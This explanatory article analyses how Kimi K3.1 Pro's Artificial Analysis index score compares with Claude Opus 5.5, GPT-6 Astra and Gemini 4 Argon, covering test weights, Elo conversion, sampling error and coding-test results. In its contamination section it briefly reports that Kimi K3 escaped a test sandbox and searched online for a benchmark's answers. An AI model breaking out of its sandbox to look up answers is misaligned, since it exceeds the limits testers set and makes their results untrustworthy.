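# How Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on benchmarks

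## The models compared and how such tests are scored

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 23 October 2026. The same day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full had 56 each, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. Moonshot had promised to make Kimi K3.1 Pro open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the program does. It therefore scored higher than two models that OpenAI and Google offer only as a service. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis announced a revised index with a different mix of tests, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, below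 both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, more post-training, the stage that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good marks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the training covered hundreds of task areas and used much more computing power than K3's post-training.

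Post-training changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, so K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), of which 104 billion are active at a time. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network with many parallel blocks in which a routing step switches on only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each token uses under 4% of the parameters, so the model takes much less computation to run than its size suggests. Anyone may download it, but few people own a machine that could run it, because the whole model has to fit in memory and takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter.

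Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts text and images and returns text. Its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once, is 1 million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts at roughly 1,500 A4 pages.

Moonshot made the model available on 23 October through its apps and its API, which lets other programs send the model requests. It released the weights on 4 November under its own licence, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face, the main public site for such files. Between those dates Moonshot had promised the weights but not released them, and Artificial Analysis still listed the model as proprietary when it published the score of 55. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot also removed material on cyberattacks from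 the training data before the open release. The company said it wanted to limit misuse and avoid extending what freely available models can do.

The five rivals are all proprietary, and two of them come from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September 2026 as the first of the Claude 5.5 family. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates it equal to Claude Fable 5.1, a more expensive Anthropic model, on most work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes it as faster and cheaper than Opus 5.5, and strongest on well-defined everyday tasks. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Sonnet 5.5 beats the larger Opus 5.5 on one coding test.

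GPT-6 Astra is the oldest of the rivals with a release date. OpenAI released it on 3 September, as Fried (2026) reported for Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), which promised access soon. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, according to Kavukcuoglu's second post on it. Muse Wonder Full comes from Meta.

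Some early accounts omitted some of these models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) placed Kimi behind only Opus 5.5, but Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 215 models, which is consistent with the two scores of 56.

### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis is a private company that tests AI models and publishes the results in free public rankings. It earns money from subscriptions to more detailed research and from private testing for businesses, including some AI developers, so it may have customers among the firms it ranks. It runs the tests itself rather than relying on the figures in developers' announcements, and it uses the same prompts and settings for every model as far as the models allow.

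Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls the company's own index a more useful synthesis than any other metric in existence. But it also says that the tests are mainly text-based and mainly in English, and that the company measures speech, other languages and most visual reasoning separately.

The index also changes as models master its tests. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that version 4.0 had already dropped three widely used tests for this reason. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared directly. Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model, scored 54 in April 2026 on the version then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The 55 from October came from harder tests, so the one-point difference understates Moonshot's progress over that half year.

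### From a task to a score

In the simplest kind of test, the model answers questions and its answers are checked. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, is one example. In an agentic test, the model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, it works at the command line of an isolated computer, where it issues a command, reads the output and decides on the next command. The version that Artificial Analysis runs allows up to 500 steps. Automatic checks then inspect the result.

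A language model by itself only produces text, so an agentic test needs a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output and enforces the limits. Harnesses differ in their tools, their instructions and how they handle a record of past steps that grows too long. Some shorten the record, but mini-swe-agent, which Artificial Analysis uses for Terminal-Bench, always shows the model the full transcript. These choices affect the score, so a benchmark result measures the model and harness together, and a developer can pick a harness that suits its own model. According to the predecessor's model card, *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, Moonshot ran K3 on the coding test DeepSWE in its own Kimi Code harness, while the test's official leaderboard lists K3 at 67.3 with mini-swe-agent.

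Reasoning effort complicates the comparison in a similar way. This setting controls how much a model works through a problem before and while it acts. More effort usually means better results, longer waits and higher bills. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three levels, which Willison lists as low, medium and max. Other developers use different names, and two labels may not represent the same amount of computation. For example, the April ranking by Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" next to Claude Opus 4.7 at "Max Effort". Each entry in a ranking is therefore best read as the result for a model at a particular effort setting.

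Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that solves a task once may fail it on the next try. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Testers often run every task several times and average the results to get a more reliable figure. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and reports pass@1 as the share of the 198 attempts that succeed, so a task solved in only one of its three attempts counts as a third of a success.

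How a test defines success matters just as much. Under all-pass grading, an attempt earns credit only if it meets every criterion. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 13 in 0.95^13, or 51%, of its attempts. At 98% per criterion, the all-pass score rises to 77%. The rule makes sense for work in which one wrong figure spoils the report, but it turns small differences in reliability into large differences in score, so a reader who sees 51% against 77% may overestimate the gap in reliability.

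These scoring methods depend on the model not having seen the answers. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, so any test on a public site may end up in it unintentionally, and a high score may then reflect memory. The usual defence is a private test set, whose questions or answers stay unpublished. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks for AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine office work across business apps, while the tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public. Even a private set is not fully protected, because its questions pass through the developer's servers when a tester uses the model through the developer's API.

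A model can also find the answers during the test itself. Constantin recounts that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and looked for a benchmark's answers online. Some testers therefore cut the internet connection, and others scan the record of each attempt and score it zero if the model looked up the solution.

### Elo ratings

Much office work has no answer key. Two consultants' slide decks may both be correct and one still clearly better. For such tasks a judge compares the work of two models on the same assignment and picks the better one, and a statistical fit turns thousands of these verdicts into one rating per model. The scale, Elo, comes from chess. If one model's rating exceeds another's by d, then

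expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two hypothetical models are rated 1,300 and 1,200, d is 100 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the comparisons. The expected share is 50% when the ratings are equal and 91% when the gap is 400.

Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, because the tester sets the scale by giving one model an arbitrary rating and fitting the rest around it. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 on its office-work test, AA-Briefcase, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at max effort to 1,600 on GDPval-AA. A rating of 1,500 is therefore above the anchor on AA-Briefcase but below it on GDPval-AA.

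The judges are language models, and a judge may favour writing that resembles its own. Artificial Analysis tries to reduce the effect of this by drawing each judge from a panel of three models. For the pairwise part of AA-Briefcase, the three come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This spreads any favouritism across three of Kimi's competitors but does not remove it, and Moonshot has no model on the panel.

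The fit also allows for bad verdicts by using a method called Crowd-BT, which adds a number for the probability that the judge's verdict follows the true order instead of reversing it. If a judge reverses the order one time in ten, the 64% in the example becomes 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 36, or about 61%. The formula above therefore gives the win rate under a faultless judge, and the rate in the raw verdicts is somewhat closer to 50%.

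### Sampling error

A test holds a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of equally good tasks would have given a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share, the typical size of the chance deviation, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of the time the score will land within 1.96 standard errors of the value that an endless supply of such tasks would give. The error is largest at p = 50%. For four tests in the October index it comes to this, counting one attempt per task:

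| Test | Tasks | Standard error at 50% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | ±12.1 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 2.0 points | ±3.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | 2,158 | 1.1 points | ±2.1 |

(AutomationBench-AA awards partial credit, so its true error is, if anything, smaller.)

It is tempting to count GDP.pdf as 500 tasks, because Artificial Analysis runs each one five times. But repeats remove only the luck of the individual attempt. They do nothing about the luck of which tasks the test contains. With k attempts per task,

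standard error = √( (V + W/k) / n )

where V is the variance of the success rate from one task to another and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Imagine that a model always solves a third of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. Three attempts per task bring the standard error down from 6.2 points to 5.4, and even infinitely many would leave it at 5.0.

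Margins this wide suggest that most gaps between leading models are noise. That conclusion is too quick, because the models face the same tasks. If a test happens to contain unusually hard ones, every score drops together and the difference between two models hardly moves. The standard error of a difference is

√( a² + b² − 2rab )

where a and b are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their results, task by task. The more the models succeed and fail on the same tasks, the more the last term takes away.

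Comparing results task by task can show a difference between models that their total scores leave uncertain. In an invented example, model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. Their separate margins of error are nearly ±10 points each and overlap heavily. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 7.0 points, and chance could easily explain it. But suppose both models solve the same 48 tasks and fail the same 38, while A alone solves 12 and B alone solves 2. Only the 14 tasks on which they differ help show which model is better. Taking this overlap into account reduces the standard error of the gap to 3.6 points and its margin of error to about ±7, which excludes zero. This calculation needs results for each task, which rankings seldom publish.

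An average over several tests is steadier than a single test score because the tests' errors partly cancel. If ten equally weighted tests each had a standard error of 5 points, their average would have a standard error of 5/√10, or 1.6 points. The standard error of the gap between two models' averages would be 2.2 points if the models' results were uncorrelated, and 1.2 points if their correlation were 0.7. Kimi K3.1 Pro led GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon by 2 points on 23 October.

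## How the October 2026 score of 55 was calculated

Artificial Analysis was using version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index on 23 October. It publishes scores as whole numbers, so rounding can change each score by up to half a point and the gap between two scores by up to one point. The last column of this table shows the range each gap could have had before rounding.

| Model | Developer | Score | Gap to Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap before rounding |
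|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | +3 | +2 to +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 56 | +1 | 0 to +2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 | +1 | 0 to +2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44 | −11 | −12 to −10 |

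The figure for Fable 5.1 dates from September, when Artificial Analysis announced v4.3 with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first. Within about a month, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored higher than both.

Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are separate entries on the index, and Full is the one that scored 56. Some press reports seem to contradict the order above because they don't give the full name. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, listed "Muse Wonder" among the models that Kimi had overtaken on the index, but the article's table shows "Wonder Full" slightly ahead of Kimi on one of the office-work tests.

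### The weights

To calculate the index, Artificial Analysis converts every test score to a scale from 0 to 100, multiplies it by the test's weight and adds up the results. The weights below come from version 4.3, and the two small updates that followed in September did not change them. The table has eleven rows for ten tests because AA-Omniscience counts twice.

| Category | Test | Task | Weight | Private questions or answers |
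|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (30%) | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| | GDPval-AA | Professional work in 44 occupations | 10% | No |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Routine work across business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Coding (20%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 10% | No |
| | SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | No |
| General (30%) | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% | Yes |
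| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers to them | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 10% | No |
| | AA-LCR | Reasoning across several long documents | 5% | No |
| Scientific reasoning (20%) | Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 10% | No |
| | CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes |

A model gains one index point for every 10 percentage points it adds on a test weighted at 10%, or for every 20 on a test weighted at 5%.

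Tests with private questions or answers make up 45% of the weight, up from 40% in v4.2. When it introduced v4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had doubled the share from v4.1 to make the index harder to game. The private tests differ in how much is kept secret. The company counts CritPt as private, for example, because its solutions are unpublished.

On launch day, Artificial Analysis marked SciCode, one of the ten tests, "Under review" but still included it in the average. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61% on SciCode, which contributed 6.1 of its 55 points. Correcting a faulty test usually moves all the models' scores in the same direction, so the order would change only if the correction favoured some models over others. Kimi would have to drop 20 percentage points relative to GPT-6 Astra on SciCode to lose its 2-point overall lead.

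### From an Elo rating to a score

AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA produce Elo ratings, which have to become scores from 0 to 100 before they can enter the average. Artificial Analysis converts the AA-Briefcase rating with this formula:

score = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating of 500 or less gives a score of 0, and a rating of 2,500 or more gives 100. The written methodology states the formula only for AA-Briefcase, but it also applies to GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*, the results page for the older model, labels both tests' scores "(Elo-500)/2000". Kimi K3.1 Pro's GDPval-AA rating of 1,846 therefore becomes 67.3, which adds 6.7 points to the index at a weight of 10%.

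After conversion, even large differences in Elo rating have little effect on the index. A model needs 200 more Elo points on GDPval-AA to gain one index point, or 133 more on AA-Briefcase, which is weighted more heavily. On GDPval-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro is rated 312 points above Kimi K3, so it would win 86% of the comparisons between them if the judge made no errors. That lead adds 1.6 points to its index score.

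The converted score also depends on the anchor for GDPval-AA, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gets 55 out of 100 by definition. If Artificial Analysis had set the anchor at 1,700 instead of 1,600, every model's index score would be half a point higher. Gaps between models within one version would stay the same, but comparisons between versions with different anchors would be inaccurate.

Ratings change as new models join the comparisons, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, though the displayed rating can keep changing. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model architectures with their index scores, gives this and rounding as the two reasons why a total recalculated from published results may differ slightly from the official one.

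### The 11-point rise from Kimi K3

Multiplying the change on each test by its weight shows where the 11 points came from. All the scores below come from Artificial Analysis through Franzen, except for K3's 22% on GDP.pdf, which comes from Artificial Analysis directly.

| Test | Weight | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points in the 55 | Gain over K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 13% | 67% | 6.70 | +5.40 |
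| GDPval-AA | 10% | 1,534 | 1,846 | 6.73 | +1.56 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 22% | 31% | 3.10 | +0.90 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 58% | 73% | 3.65 | +0.75 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 47% | 52% | 5.20 | +0.50 |
| CritPt | 10% | 23% | 25% | 2.50 | +0.20 |
| SciCode | 10% | 59% | 61% | 6.10 | +0.20 |
| AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR (by subtraction) | 35% | | | 21.0 | +1.5 |
| Total | 100% | 44 | 55 | 55 | +11 |

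Terminal-Bench accounts for about half of the 11-point rise. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 67% of the 198 attempts (roughly 133), up from 13% (25) for K3. If the index left out Terminal-Bench and scaled up the other weights to compensate, the rise would be about 6 points.

K3's starting score on Terminal-Bench was unusually low. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 47 on the index when v4.3 came out, three points above K3's 44, but solved 39.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. If K3 had matched that percentage, its total would have been almost 47 and the rise about 8 points instead of 11. Part of the gain therefore came from fixing one severe weakness, which is a real improvement but a narrower one than an 11-point rise suggests.

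The other agentic tests in the table, GDPval-AA and AutomationBench-AA, together added 2.3 points. Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and SciCode account for 30% of the weight and together added 0.9 points. Franzen concluded that the model had improved more at carrying out tasks than at reasoning in general, and these figures support that conclusion.

The last row of the table is a remainder, and rounding makes it uncertain. K3's own results help to narrow it down. Its AA-Briefcase rating of 1,496 is worth 7.5 index points and its 88.7% on AA-LCR another 4.4. When K3 came out in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 46% on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 51%, which together are worth 7.1. That makes 19.0 points from these three tests and 43.5 from all ten, right at the edge of what rounds to 44. (The close match is also evidence that the Elo formula applies to both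 tests.)

If K3's exact total was near 43.5, the rise before rounding was probably closer to 11.5 points, and the three tests contributed about 2 of them. AA-LCR could have added at most 0.6, because K3 was already close to the maximum score. The rest must have come from AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience or both. A gain of 2 points would require about 270 more Elo points on AA-Briefcase alone, or 13 more percentage points on both parts of AA-Omniscience.

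### The gaps to the rivals

The same method partly explains Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 3 points. Franzen gives both models' results on five of the tests:

| Test | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Effect on Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 52% | 61% | +0.90 |
| CritPt | 10% | 25% | 32% | +0.70 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | 1,846 | 1,866 | +0.10 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 73% | 70% | −0.15 |
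| GDP.pdf | 10% | 31% | 26% | −0.50 |
| Sum | 45% | | | +1.05 |

These five tests account for about 1 point of Opus's 3-point lead. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which can't have helped Opus, so the other 2 points or so must come from AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR and SciCode. On the tests in the table, Opus is ahead mainly because of academic questions and physics. A user who wants a model for office automation could reasonably give those tests less weight, which would narrow the gap.

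Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 73% on AutomationBench-AA, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 59.1% and 68.5% when Artificial Analysis announced v4.3. These differences put Kimi ahead by 0.8 and 0.2 index points. Astra scored higher on GDP.pdf, with 33.2% to Kimi's 31%, which reduces Kimi's lead by 0.2 points. Astra's GDP.pdf score comes from v4.2, and v4.3 changed how models receive large page images, so the two scores may not be exactly comparable. Together, the three benchmarks make up a quarter of the index's weight and account for 0.8 points of Kimi's 2-point lead. Some of the other 1.2 points came from GDPval-AA, where only Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full had higher ratings than Kimi.

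Kimi's lead over Astra depends less on Terminal-Bench than its gain over K3 does. If that test were removed and the other weights scaled up, Kimi would score about 53.7 and Astra 52.3, and the lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.3.

Gemini 4 Argon also scored 53. Kimi scored higher than both Argon and Astra on Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA. A model would lead its rival by 2 points if it solved 13 more of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and matched it on every other test.

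### Which gaps exceed the error

Rounding alone can't reverse a gap of 2 points or more, as the first table shows. But the 1-point leads of Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full over Kimi could be close to zero before rounding.

Sampling error is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis calculates 95% confidence intervals for its Elo ratings, but its methodology states no margin of error for the index as a whole. A rough estimate is possible from the size of the tests. Most of the error comes from small tests with a large weight, and three of these report the share of tasks solved: Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 66 tasks, CritPt with 70 and GDP.pdf with 100. At Kimi's scores, and counting one attempt per task, their standard errors are 5.8, 5.2 and 4.6 percentage points. Each has a weight of 10%, so together they give the index a standard error of

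√(0.58² + 0.52² + 0.46²) = 0.9 points

The other tests would raise this figure somewhat, and the repeated attempts would lower it. If two models each have a standard error of 0.9 and their results are uncorrelated, the gap between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.5 points. If the task-by-task correlation is 0.7, the value used earlier as an illustration, the margin falls to ±1.4 points.

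By this estimate, the 1-point gaps between Kimi and both Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full are too small to rank the models. Opus 5.5's 3-point lead exceeds both margins, though only narrowly if the results are unrelated, and the lead may have been as small as 2 points before rounding. The 11-point rise over K3 is far larger than chance would produce.

Kimi's 2-point leads over GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon exceed the sampling error only if the models' results are strongly correlated, which is likely but unconfirmed. The evidence favours Kimi on this set of tests and weights, but it is not conclusive.

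### Why Kimi K3 went from 57 to 44

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 55 in October 2026 isn't directly comparable with the 57 that Kimi K3 scored in July, because Artificial Analysis made the index much harder between those dates. K3, which had not changed, scored 44 on the harder index, 11 points below K3.1 Pro.

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1 | June | Harder tests of terminal work, customer support and office work | 57 |
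| v4.1.1 | August | New grading models; updated customer-support test | 60 |
| v4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in, GPQA Diamond out; new weights | about 50 (recalculated) |
| v4.3 to v4.3.2 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA in; later, new judges and a new method of fitting Elo ratings | 44 |

The score first rose with v4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said raised scores slightly because the new graders were more reliable. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* lists K3 at 60 on that version. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GDPval-AA 20% of v4.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 16% and a banking customer-support test called τ³-Banking 14%, with smaller shares for the rest. K3's results under those weights add up to 60.1, which matches the listed score.

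Version 4.2 shifted weight away from tests on which K3 did well. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which K3 scored 93.5%, because the best models had nearly mastered it. It also reduced the weight of Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which K3 scored 85.0%, from 16% to 10%. It gave a quarter of the total weight to AA-Briefcase, on which K3's rating converts to about 50 out of 100, and GDP.pdf, on which K3 scored 22%. It raised the weight of CritPt, on which K3 scored only 23%, from 6% to 10%. With the new weights, K3's results add up to about 50.

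The changes in v4.3 lowered K3's index score by another 6 or 7 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1 at the same weight, and K3 scored 12.6% on the new version, down from 85.0% on the old one, which lowered its index score by 7.2 points. Replacing τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA added 0.6 points, because K3 scored 58% on the new test and 46% on the old one.

Changes to the Elo scale had a smaller effect. K3's GDPval-AA rating fell from 1,668 in July to 1,534 in October, which accounts for 0.7 index points at the October weight. Artificial Analysis moved the anchor in both v4.2 and v4.3.2, and the second update also introduced the Crowd-BT method. The company says this last change shifted the ratings but largely kept the models in the same order.

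Other models lost points too. Claude Opus 5, which led the index in August with 63, fell 12 points to 51 when v4.3 came out. K3 fell 16 points, and its weakness on the new Terminal-Bench probably explains much of the difference.

Moonshot's progress is therefore easiest to see by comparing models scored on the same version. According to Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 13 points higher than Kimi K2.6 on v4.1. On v4.3.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3. The two gains can't be added together because they come from different versions.

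## Independent tests of coding and office work

Artificial Analysis has tested the models on two kinds of coding work and three kinds of office work. In all five tests, the model has to use tools to produce a finished result. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led two of the tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon led one each.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
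|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67% | below Kimi | 64% | 59.1% | below Kimi |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.5% | 46% | 42% | 42% | 25.7% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73% | 70% | below Argon | 68.5% | 78% |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1,846 | 1,866 | below Kimi | below Kimi | below Kimi |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | below Sonnet | below Sonnet | 1,812 | below Sonnet | below Sonnet |

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

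Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute develop Terminal-Bench with volunteers. Each of the 66 tasks has a written instruction and a time limit. The tasks cover software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Artificial Analysis counts an attempt as a success only if it passes all of the task's tests, which run in a separate container where the model can't tamper with them.

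Terminal-Bench 4.0 omits eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0: two that all the latest models solved five times out of five, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions and two with unresolved faults. It also includes fixes to 19 tasks whose instructions, environments or tests had caused problems.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the equivalent of two more tasks than Sonnet 5.5 and about five more than Astra. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi is 65.7%, a difference of about three attempts in 198.

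If only one attempt is counted for each of the 66 tasks, the standard errors are 5.8 percentage points for Kimi, 5.9 for Sonnet and 6.1 for Astra. The 95% margin of error for the gap between Kimi and either rival is about ±16 points if the models' results are unrelated, and ±9 if their task-by-task correlation is 0.7. Kimi's leads of 3 points over Sonnet and 8 over Astra are smaller than both margins. Including the repeated attempts narrows the margins somewhat, but this could at most bring the lead over Astra to the edge of statistical significance. Kimi clearly belongs to the leading group on this test, but 66 tasks are too few to establish that it is the best.

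Kimi's 27-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds both margins. Its 15-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 52.0% when Artificial Analysis introduced the test, exceeds only the narrower one.

Some published margins of error look much narrower than these. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists Grok 4.6 at 20.3% ± 3.1 on the same 66 tasks. With one attempt per task, the standard error at that score is 5.0 points. The ±3.1 therefore probably covers only random variation between attempts and leaves out variation from the choice of tasks.

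### Why Kimi K3 scored 13%

Chance can't explain the 54-point gap between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. On the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3 scored 85.0%, not far below the best result Artificial Analysis lists, which is 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

Time limits are an obvious possible explanation, because K3 was slow. In July, Artificial Analysis found that K3 took 56.4 minutes on average for an AA-Briefcase task, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5. It generated 120,000 tokens per task, which takes 53 minutes at the 38 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis lists for K3. K3.1 Pro ran at 77 tokens per second when it came out, so it would generate the same amount of text in 26 minutes. With a 40-minute limit, K3 would fail a task that K3.1 Pro would pass with exactly the same output.

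When the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, it planned to tune the timeouts in the next major release. Version 4.0 changed the time and computing limits, and K3's 12.6% comes from that version.

But speed is unlikely to be the main cause. Moonshot sells a faster version of the new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists it at 16.3 minutes per index task, against 38.6 for the standard version, and gives both the same score on the revised index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of that index. If the testers ran the two versions separately and the other results were equal, more than doubling the speed changed the Terminal-Bench score by less than 10 points. This evidence only covers K3.1 Pro, though, and K3 may have been closer to the time limits.

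Other models of K3's generation also did badly. Snorkel AI lists Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 at 12.4% each, almost the same as K3. Those two ran in their developers' own harnesses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new tasks were too hard for many models that had looked strong a few months before.

Faulty grading is an unlikely explanation. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers, the programs that check the results, and Artificial Analysis lists K3 at 12.6% on that version too. The harness can't be the whole explanation, because K3 scored 67.3 on DeepSWE using the same harness, mini-swe-agent.

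K3's handling of the command line is a more likely explanation. In Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, K3 scores below average for the reliability of its shell commands, while K3.1 Pro scores well above average. Such a weakness would do more damage in a long task, where later steps build on earlier ones. For example, mini-swe-agent stops shell commands after 30 seconds by default, so a model has to run longer computations in the background and retrieve the results later. A model that fails to do this loses work, even if it generates text quickly.

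K3 may therefore have failed some tasks because it was too slow, but most of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at command-line work after Moonshot trained it further. Knowing what share of K3's failed attempts ended at the time limit would settle the question.

### FrontierCode 2.0

The second coding test, FrontierCode, has 132 private tasks in which the model must change the code of a real, existing project. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, built the test with maintainers of open-source projects, the people who decide which outside contributions to accept. It is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the model's change into the project.

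Hidden tests check what the code does, and a language model, GPT-6 Luna, judges it against a list of criteria. No maintainer reads the models' work during the test. Some checks are "blocking", and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero. An attempt that passes them all gets a score based on the weighted criteria, so it can still get less than full marks. Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts per task in its own harness, Stirrup, with up to 500 turns and a time limit. If time runs out, the grader marks the code as the model left it.

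Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first results on 27 October. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, followed by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 42% each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest among the open-weight models, with 28%. In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) reports 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 25.7% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are average grades, not shares of acceptable changes. No attempt can score above 100%, so Kimi must have passed all the blocking checks in at least 25.5% of its attempts, and Opus in at least 46%. The true shares are higher if any of the passing attempts lost marks on other criteria.

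Here Kimi trails Opus by 20.5 points and Astra by 16.5, which are larger gaps than chance would produce. The margin of error for each gap is about ±11 points, even if the models' results are unrelated. Kimi's differences from Argon and DeepSeek are too small to distinguish from chance, as is Opus's 4-point lead over Astra.

### Why the two coding tests disagree

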